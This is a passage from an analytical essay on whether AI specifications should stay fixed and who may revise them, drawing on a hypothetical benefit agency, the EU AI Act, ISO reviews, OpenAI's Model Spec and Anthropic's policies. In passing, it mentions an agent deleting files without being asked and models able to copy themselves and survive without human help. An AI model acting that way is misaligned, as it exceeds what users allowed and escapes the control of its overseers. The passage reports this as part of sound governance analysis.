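3. Therefore, if people want to rank systems or follow them over time, the specification should stay fixed.

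Suppose the agency has four regional offices with equal numbers of immigrant claimants. Between 2028 and 2031, it raises the maximum share of honest immigrants whom each office's software may wrongly flag from 2% to 6%.

| Office | 2028 | Result at the 2% limit | 2031 | Result at the 6% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1.5% | Pass | 3.0% | Pass |
| East | 1.8% | Pass | 4.5% | Pass |
| South | 2.5% | Fail | 5.0% | Pass |
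| West | 4.0% | Fail | 5.5% | Pass |

Every office got worse, and the average error rate rose from 2.45% to 4.5%, yet a minister could announce that the number of offices meeting the standard had doubled.

The agency can fix this by publishing the error rates as well as the passes and failures. Anyone can then apply the old limit to the new figures and see that no office would have passed in 2031. This is easy when only the limit changes. If the agency also changes what it measures, for example from wrongful suspensions to days people go without money, it has to calculate both measures for at least one year so that readers can see how much of any change comes from the new definition. It may be unable to do this for earlier years if nobody kept the records.

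The neural-network competition shows how tools can be compared without a permanent specification. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 the organisers tested all the tools on hardware of equal cost and required teams to choose their tools' settings before the final test sets became public. The results within the round are therefore comparable, and the organisers can still choose different benchmarks for the next one.

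Assessors can also compare systems without reusing the same test cases. Nessler and colleagues reject fixed test sets for certification but accept them in research, where the purpose is to compare training methods under identical conditions. To compare two benefit systems in actual use, the agency can draw new claims each time, as long as it draws them the same way.

### Protection from the majority

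None of the arguments so far gives the agency a reason to refuse what the voters want. The argument from rights does:

1. Some requirements protect people's basic rights.
2. Basic rights should hold even when most people would prefer to ignore them.
3. A specification that follows majority opinion will lose these requirements when the majority turns against them.
4. Therefore, these requirements should not follow majority opinion.

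In the benefit case, the new limit would allow another 400 immigrants, all of them honest, to lose their payments wrongly. The limit is meant to protect honest claimants, and an honest immigrant needs the money as much as anyone else does. Supporters of the change might answer that fraud is more common among immigrants. That could be a reason to check more of their claims, but not to protect honest immigrants less. Marmor's account of what makes a rule general supports this point. A rule should apply to people because of some feature that is relevant to its purpose, as a rule against pollution should apply to polluters. Being unpopular is not relevant to the purpose of the limit.

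The best reply is that a fixed text preserves whatever its authors put in it. If the agency had started with a limit of 6% for immigrants, keeping the specification fixed would have preserved the injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites apartheid law in South Africa to show that officials can draft laws impeccably and apply them consistently while oppressing people. Some legal philosophers therefore include human rights in the rule of law, while others treat them as a separate ideal. On either view, the content of the requirement protects the immigrants, and stability helps them only if that content is good. Marmor similarly argues that the more strictly lawmakers pursue consistency with past decisions, the more they entrench old mistakes.

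Allowing the agency to add protections but never remove them would not be enough to avoid this, because protections can conflict. To reduce wrongful suspensions from 2% to 1%, for example, the agency might have to collect bank records from every claimant, which would reduce their privacy. A rule that permitted only additions would not help the agency choose between preventing wrongful suspensions and protecting privacy.

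The specification might work better if it permanently required the same limit for immigrants as for everyone else but let the limit itself change. Voters could still raise it to 6%, but then up to 5,400 of the other 90,000 honest claimants would lose their payments too, compared with 1,800 at 2%. Many voters who would accept the higher rate for immigrants would not accept it for themselves or their relatives. A shared limit protects immigrants less well if voters dislike benefit claimants in general, so the agency might also need an upper limit that no majority could raise.

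People will disagree about which requirements should be permanent. Marmor argues that a society with several moral outlooks has to make its laws by compromise, and that no group should expect to turn its whole moral view into law. The permanent core should therefore be small. A campaigner may feel as strongly about the wording of the agency's letters as about equal error rates, but if every strongly held view became permanent, the people who happened to write the specification would decide everything for their successors.

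A permanent text also does not guarantee that officials will follow it. If they stop investigating errors that affect immigrants, the limit stays at 2% on paper while the software exceeds it. Fuller's condition that officials apply rules as announced matters here at least as much as constancy.

### Planning

Developers have a more practical reason to want a stable requirement:

1. Developers have to pay for compliance in advance and recover the cost over several years.
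2. They will make this investment only if they expect the requirement to last long enough.
3. Society benefits when they make it.
4. Therefore, the requirement should stay fixed.

Legal thinkers have long made the same case for law in general. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, thought that secure expectations let people plan their lives, and the economist Friedrich Hayek wanted governments to act by rules announced beforehand so that people could foresee what officials would do. The British judge Tom Bingham observed that nobody would choose to do business involving large sums in a country where the parties' rights and obligations were undecided. None of this shows how long an AI requirement has to last before developers will invest.

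A limit guaranteed for a set period can be worth more to a company than a nominally permanent one that the agency might drop. Suppose the agency's contractor must spend €3 million to reduce wrongful flags among immigrants to 2%, and would earn an extra €1 million for each year it meets this limit. If there is a 40% chance at the end of every year that the agency will abandon the limit, it will last 1/0.4 = 2.5 years on average. The contractor can then expect to earn €2.5 million, which is less than the investment, so it has no financial reason to invest. If the agency instead guarantees the limit for four years and promises nothing afterwards, the contractor earns €4 million and makes a profit of €1 million.

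Developers can also plan for a change if they know when it is coming. Marmor mentions technology-forcing laws, which set standards that nobody can yet meet so that industry will invest in research. The agency could announce a limit of 2% now and 1% in four years, which would give contractors much more reason to keep improving than a permanent 2% limit would. Such announcements work only if developers believe them, and the EU's postponement of its requirements for high-risk AI systems shows that announced dates can change.

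Developers' plans should not always decide whether the specification stays fixed. Marmor points out that the law may rightly require precautions so expensive that an activity stops being profitable. If researchers discover that the screening software drives some claimants into homelessness, the contractor's unrecovered €3 million is a reason to compensate it or allow a short transition, but hardly a reason to leave the limit unchanged for another three years.

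Raising the limit for immigrants would hurt the contractor who had invested in meeting the old one, because a cheaper competitor could now win the contract. The planning argument therefore counts against the change, but only until the guaranteed period ends. Claimants also make plans, and a family that needs the benefit to pay its rent has more to lose from a sudden suspension than a company has from a revised specification. A rule with a known end date protects the family only until that date.

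### A fixed period, a fixed core or a fixed whole

The five arguments require different things to stay fixed, and for different lengths of time.

| Argument | What has to stay fixed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | The version used to judge a decision | From before the decision until people have judged it |
| Verification | The statement that the assessor proves or tests | From the start of the assessment until the certificate expires |
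| Comparison | The measure and the limit | Across all the results that people want to compare |
| Protection | Requirements that secure basic rights | Indefinitely |
| Planning | The requirement that developers invest in | Long enough for them to recover the cost |

Four of the five arguments support keeping the specification fixed for a known period. The fifth, the argument from rights, supports making a few requirements permanent. An agency can accept all five. It could make equal limits for all groups permanent, keep the 2% figure for four years at a time, and publish the error rates so that people can compare one period with the next. Under this arrangement, the 65% of voters could never get a harsher limit for immigrants alone.

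Even the permanent core would need occasional interpretation. Suppose the software flags equal shares of honest immigrants and other honest claimants, but officers take twice as long to clear the immigrants. A core that covers only flags would not address the delay. One that requires "equal treatment" would, but an assessor cannot test equal treatment until somebody defines it. It is safer to make the principle permanent than to make the measure permanent.

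A specification can also keep the same wording while what it requires changes. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss an approach in which an AI system has to act for a person's benefit without knowing at first what the person wants, and learns this from the person's behaviour and feedback. A requirement that the system be "provably beneficial" to the person might never need rewriting, but what the system had to do would change with the person's wishes. If the benefit agency had a permanent requirement to treat claimants "as the public thinks fair", it would give immigrants no protection, because the permitted error rate could still rise as public opinion changed.

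Hardly anyone seems to think that a whole specification should never change, and critics mostly attribute this view to others. Tzeng and Dignum write that some research assumes that values are static, such as work that represents privacy by preferences defined in advance. But a researcher can hold preferences constant to make a problem manageable without believing that they will never change. Großmann finds the idea that alignment can be solved "once and for all" (Großmann's phrase) in a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants AI development to stop until somebody solves the alignment problem. However, a solution could be a reliable way of keeping AI systems responsive as people's values change.

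A level 7 specification comes closest to being complete and fixed. If it encoded everything that people might want in all contexts, including future ones, nobody would have to revise it. However, Dalrymple and colleagues describe it as the far end of a scale and do not require it for their approach. Someone who believes that moral truths never change could welcome such a specification in principle, but would still have to correct every earlier draft as people discovered what it had left out.

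## Who may revise the standard, and by what procedure

The benefit agency could raise its limit for immigrants from 2 to 6 in 100 only if somebody had the power to rewrite its specification. Almost everyone accepts that specifications sometimes need correcting, so it matters who holds that power and what procedure they must follow. Legislators, standards committees and AI companies already revise requirements for AI, but their procedures differ in who may propose a change, who decides, how often they decide and whether the old text stays public.

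### The AI Act and its first revision

The EU ordinarily amends the AI Act through a proposal by the European Commission that both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must adopt. For some changes, the Commission can instead use a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Article 7 of the Act lets the Commission use this procedure to add uses to the high-risk list in Annex III if they are at least as risky as those already there. The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided that people's overall protection does not fall.

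This shortcut works only within the eight areas that Annex III names, such as education and employment. The Commission could use it to add a new kind of software for managing employees. Companion chatbots as such belong to none of the eight areas, so adding them would take an ordinary amendment, even if most Europeans came to want them included. A new prohibition would also take an ordinary amendment.

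The Act as adopted in 2024 also sets dates for reviews. Every year, the Commission must consider whether the high-risk list and the prohibitions need changing. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must consider wider changes, such as new areas for Annex III. A report on the whole Act is due by August 2029. None of these reviews has to lead to a change. The EU's legal website keeps every amendment and dated versions of the full Act, so the old texts stay public.

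In November 2025, outside any scheduled review, the Commission proposed the first major revision, which moved the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The revision came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists new prohibitions and a larger enforcement role for the Commission's AI Office among the other changes.

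The official reason for the delay was that the harmonised standards were late. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* calls this the primary rationale, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports a wish to give companies the standards and guidelines before the duties began. The Commission had first asked for the standards by April 2025, so they were indeed late. But delay was not the only option, because the Act lets the Commission write its own specifications when the standards bodies do not deliver, though writing those would also have taken time.

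Companies had also asked for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause in an open letter. The Commission refused, then proposed a delay four months later. This suggests the pressure had some effect, although the lack of standards had also become more urgent by then. Under the Commission's proposal, the duties would have started soon after the standards were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest for Annex III systems. Parliament and the Council made December 2027 the fixed date, which is easier to plan for but delays protection for job applicants even if the standards are ready early.

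Changing values explain the delay least well, because it changed when recruitment software has to meet the requirements and raised no new question about what fair treatment is. The new prohibitions look more like a response to public feeling, but they address a gap in the law that new technology exposed. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, from 2 December 2026 they ban AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent or depict child sexual abuse. Most people would have objected to such images before any AI system could make them.

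### Committees and five-year reviews

Under ISO's rules, its national members vote at least every five years on whether to confirm, revise or withdraw each international standard. A member or committee can propose a revision earlier. A new edition needs the support of two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote, and fails if more than a quarter of all votes are against it. If 40 votes are cast, 11 votes against are enough to keep the old edition in place.

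ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, dates from December 2023, so its first regular review is due by the end of 2028. A revision can then take up to three years. If nobody starts a revision early, a change in values that began just after publication could take eight years to reach the text. That might be quick enough for values that shift between generations, but it would be slow for demands that arise within a year or two of a new product.

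The European bodies also review their standards at least every five years, but for harmonised standards the committees share the decision with the Commission. The Commission requests the standard and decides whether to publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The legal presumption of compliance applies only after the reference is published. When a new edition replaces an old one, the Commission can let both carry that presumption for a time so that manufacturers can adapt.

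Values get into these standards mainly through the people who attend the meetings. National delegations consist largely of experts whose employers pay for their time, which favours big companies. European organisations for consumers and workers can comment but not vote. Outsiders also find changes to a standard harder to follow than changes to a law, because ISO lists its withdrawn editions but usually charges for the text. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public has an overriding interest in access to harmonised standards because they have legal effects.

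*Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), by the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, draws on certification in fields such as aerospace, cybersecurity and sustainability. Its third lesson is that a certification system has to withstand changes that would undermine it and still be open to improvement. Withstanding such changes matters most where certifiers might compete by being lenient. Being open to improvement includes being able to remove a certification body that performs badly. Scandals helped bring about wider reforms in sustainability schemes, and the unit urges people in AI not to wait for scandals before making reforms.

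The lesson is sensible but doesn't explain how to find the right balance. The team's example of flexibility, expelling a careless certifier, changes who applies the standard but not what it requires. A scheme could expel certifiers quickly and still be slow to revise its requirements.

### How developers revise their own rules

AI companies write specifications for their own models and can change them much faster. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, in May 2024 and gave the public two weeks to comment. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can now propose a change, and a group from several departments approves the final text. Most updates follow from public feedback, problems found in testing, changes in safety policy or new products.

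Old versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) stay online under their dates, so outsiders can compare them. The February 2025 version called its highest rules "platform-level", and by October OpenAI called them "root-level". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* explain that the change also placed these rules above instructions in the system prompt, which had previously shared their rank. But readers have to look for such changes, because OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced in February 2025 that the company would not write a blog post about every update.

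Two later revisions tightened the rules on the harms that worry parents about companion chatbots. In October 2025, OpenAI added a root-level section that discourages language likely to isolate users or make them emotionally dependent on the model. In December, it added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model should refuse sexualised or violent role-play and encourage teenagers to involve adults they trust when there are signs of danger.

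The version of 29 October 2026 loosened a different rule, on side effects such as an agent deleting files without being asked while tidying a folder. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), compared the two versions and found that this rule had moved from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. The practical difference may be small, since users could already authorise side effects. The same revision added a section on supporting human oversight and a root-level instruction to treat side effects as real even in what looks like a simulation.

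Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI also removed most of its detailed guidance on style, because the right style depends on each user's language, culture and preferences. Under another new principle, the model should follow relevant social norms. Rules like these need less rewriting when customs change, because the model is supposed to identify the customs itself. But they are harder to test, since the assessor has to know which norms were relevant.

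Anthropic has moved further in this direction with the constitution for its model, Claude. The 2023 version was mainly a list of principles. The new version, announced in Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), runs to more than 10,000 words and explains the reasons for its guidance. The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter* reports that strict rules now cover only a few absolute prohibitions. Anthropic worried that a rule such as always recommending professional help in emotional conversations could teach Claude to care more about following procedure than about helping. An assessor could check compliance with that rule by counting, but checking for good judgment requires someone to judge each conversation. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude and promises to be open about where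 the model's behaviour departs from it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a separate document for catastrophic risks, links safety measures to what the company's models can do. It has the most explicit revision procedure of the three. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and list the changes from the previous version.

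| Document | Who proposes a change | Who decides | How often | Old versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | European Commission | Parliament and Council | Major reviews every four years, amendments at any time | Public |
| High-risk uses within Annex III's areas | European Commission | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Review every year | Public |
| ISO standards | National members and committees | Vote of national members | Review at least every five years | Listed, usually for sale |
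| Model Spec | Anyone at OpenAI | OpenAI staff from several departments | At least five times from September 2025 to October 2026 | Public |
| Claude's constitution | Anthropic | Anthropic | List of 2023, rewritten in January 2026 | 2023 list still public |
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Chief executive and responsible officer | Anthropic's board, after consulting the Trust | Eight times from October 2024 to July 2026 | Public |

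Readers can follow individual requirements through the policy's change log. Five of the eight revisions came between February and July 2026, and the changes went in both directions.

| Date | Change to the Responsible Scaling Policy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A new threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research | Tighter |
| October 2024 | Up to six months between full evaluations, instead of three | Looser |
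| May 2025 | One security standard no longer has to cover sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | No more general promise to pause if required safeguards are not ready | Looser |
| April 2026 | The Trust has to approve the outside reviewers of risk reports | Tighter |
| July 2026 | Complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Looser |
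| July 2026 | Anthropic has to disclose when it has removed material from a public risk report | Tighter |

### When the author also has to comply

A developer that can rewrite its own standard can always meet it. The change to the evaluation interval shows how this could happen. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The new version doubled the interval because, Anthropic said, the shorter one had made its teams put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. That may be true, and the company reported the lapse itself, but under the new interval the same tests would have been almost three months early.

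The timing of the May 2025 change also invites suspicion. Eight days after Anthropic narrowed the security standard, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, so theft by a few skilled employees mattered less. A company often discovers flaws in a requirement when it first has to apply it, but it also learns then how burdensome the requirement is.

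OpenAI has a similar choice when training produces behaviour that conflicts with its Model Spec. The company calls this a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the Spec. It also aims to keep the Spec at most about three months ahead of what its models do, so that the standard stays close to what the company can soon achieve. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, current models do not yet fully meet the October 2026 version. OpenAI could close that gap by changing either the models or the Spec.

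The best argument for letting companies revise their own rules is that early rules are often mistaken. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. A year later the company concluded that this ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't justify those safeguards. It also found that tests specified in advance soon became outdated. OpenAI's Model Spec once included an instruction for models to show their work on difficult calculations, which newer models learn to do anyway. If companies could never correct such rules, they would waste effort on the wrong tests and would probably promise less to begin with.

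This reply applies less well to the promise to pause. Anthropic had promised to stop developing more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the February 2026 version dropped that promise but lowered none of the safeguards already in use, and added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. The company argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive thought unilateral commitments made no sense in those conditions.

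In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders regard this as a broken commitment. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy might change as they learned more, but never that it depended on competitors adopting something similar. Mowshowitz adds in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details* that everything depends on trust because the company can change the text at any time.

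Anthropic revised its policy without claiming to have learned that the old safeguards were unnecessary. The new policy still describes what would keep catastrophic risks low, in a column of recommendations for the whole industry. A second column lists what the company plans to do alone. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. The revision therefore separated the standard from the promise to meet it. This is more honest than rewriting the standard to match the promise, because readers can see the gap, but it also lets Anthropic comply with its policy while falling short of what the same document recommends. OpenAI allowed for a similar retreat in April 2025, when it revised its safety framework so that it could adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

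### Experiments in asking the public

Some developers have tried letting outsiders help write the rules. For Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers turned the most widely supported proposals into a constitution and trained a model on it. About half of the public constitution's content overlapped with the one Anthropic's staff had written. The model trained on the public constitution did about as well on tests of language and mathematics as a model trained on the staff's version, and it showed less bias in all nine social categories tested.

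The software grouped participants who voted alike and looked for statements that appealed to every group. Apart from a small correction for statements with few votes, it scored each statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agreed. Suppose one group contains 80% of the participants and the other 20%. If 95% of the large group and 10% of the small group support a statement, it has 78% support overall but scores only 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095. A statement that 70% of each group supports has less support overall but ranks higher, with a score of 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49.

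This prevents a large group from outvoting a small one, but only if the small group votes distinctively enough for the software to find it. A few disabled participants spread across both groups would get no special weight. The method also leaves out statements that divide people. The constitution included neither the statements that put the common good above individual liberty nor those that did the reverse, so the public's text offered no guidance on a question where a chatbot might most need it.

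In 2025 OpenAI tried a different design. It asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions, then compared their rankings with those implied by the Model Spec. The rankings mostly agreed. OpenAI changed the Spec on some of the points where they differed, and in its September 2025 notes it credited several improvements to this process. In January 2026 its researchers published CoVal, a dataset for which participants also wrote down and rated the criteria behind their choices. Those criteria help anyone revising a standard to distinguish a considered objection from a passing dislike.

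In both companies' experiments, the developer chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. The samples were also small for a product with users all over the world. If 1,000 people were split equally among 20 countries, the margin of error for each country's 50 people would be about 14 percentage points, even with perfectly random sampling.

Both experiments asked people at only one point in time, so neither measured how values change. A company that repeated either experiment years later would also need to ask participants how much they had used its chatbots, in case the chatbots had influenced their answers.

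### Principles from a fair process

The philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, who both work at Google, give public input a larger role in *A matter of principle?* (2025). They reject two common targets for AI alignment: the intentions of the people using a system, and the formula that AI should be helpful, honest and harmless. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems affect many people who disagree about values and whose claims can conflict.
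2. The way a system treats these people needs a justification that they could accept despite their disagreement.
3. Neither the user's intentions nor a developer's list of good qualities provides one.
4. Principles that come from a fair process can.
5. Therefore, developers should align AI systems with such principles.

The lending program has to choose between treating equally reliable borrowers alike and approving equal shares of two groups. Following the bank's intentions would leave out the applicants, and requiring the program to be "harmless" doesn't settle which refusals count as harm. A fair process would give the bank and both groups of applicants a say, and could reach a different answer for loans than for hospital beds. Under the proposal, a system might also stop being aligned without any change in its behaviour, if people revised the principles for good reasons.

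Critics reply that this only moves the dispute to what is fair. Großmann raised this difficulty, and the voting example shows how serious it is. A simple majority vote would rank the statement with 78% support first, while the method that multiplies the groups' shares would choose the other one. Both rules are defensible, but neither is neutral. People can disagree just as sharply about who may take part, such as whether a lending panel should include only applicants or also savers whose money the bank might lose.

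No procedure can avoid moral judgments, as the reply says, but people who cannot agree on the fairest procedure may still agree that some are unfair. Hardly anyone outside the bank would accept a process in which the bank chose the panel, wrote the questions and kept the result secret. People also often accept a decision they dislike when they had a real chance to influence it and know when they can challenge it. Fair processes are therefore a better guide to who should revise a standard than to what it should contain. Permanent protections are still needed, because a panel of 100 people could give everyone a fair hearing and then vote for a harsher limit on immigrants.

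### Safeguards for revision

Dated versions are the easiest safeguard to provide. Without them, outsiders could not have shown that OpenAI's rule on side effects had moved, or compared Anthropic's two evaluation intervals. They work best when the old wording stays next to the result. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* does this for the company's safety goals. One entry preserves a February 2026 goal to find ways around Anthropic's own safeguards at least as well as outside participants in its reward programme had. It also gives the original deadline of January 2027 and the date in October 2026 when Anthropic considered the goal complete. A reader can check that the company did not make the goal easier along the way, although Anthropic still judged its own success.

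Like the benefit agency, a company that changes a requirement should report results under both the old and new versions. OpenAI acknowledges that its published scores for older models are slightly lower partly because it tested those models against newer policies.

Stated reasons let others judge whether a revision corrects a mistake, fills a gap, follows a change in values or makes compliance easier. The reasons need to be specific, because one such as "greater flexibility" would fit almost any change. When Anthropic explained why it excluded insiders, it named the threat it had in mind, so a security expert can dispute the explanation.

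Notice periods vary widely. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) appeared on 8 October and took effect on 12 November, which gave customers five weeks to prepare for new rules on how they may use its models. The EU's new prohibitions came with about four months' notice. Yet when Anthropic changes the safety policy that binds the company itself, it can publish the change on the day it takes effect. Employees, customers and governments who rely on that policy need a warning as much as customers who have to obey the usage rules.

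Having an outsider decide on changes would answer the objection that a developer can always meet its own standard. None of the companies' documents gives an outsider that power. Anthropic's Trust approves the reviewers of risk reports, but the board only has to consult the Trust about changing the policy. The yearly outside review checks whether the company followed its main procedures, so a company that had properly approved a bad change would pass. The American system for medical devices is stricter, because a manufacturer cannot relax the limits in its approved plan without going back to the FDA.

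Bodies outside the company have weaknesses too. The White House could instruct NIST to remove topics from its framework, and European legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems after companies asked for a pause. An outside decision-maker therefore also needs fixed terms of office, a duty to publish its reasons, and some independence from the government of the day.

These safeguards slow revision, which matters less for some changes than for others. A company could be allowed to tighten a requirement immediately, but have to give notice and get outside approval before loosening one. A change that gives some people more protection and others less, as when the benefit agency collects everyone's bank records to reduce wrongful suspensions, should count as loosening for those who get less. If a rule turned out to be dangerous, the company could suspend it immediately for a short period.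 The rule would then return unless the outside body agreed to the change.
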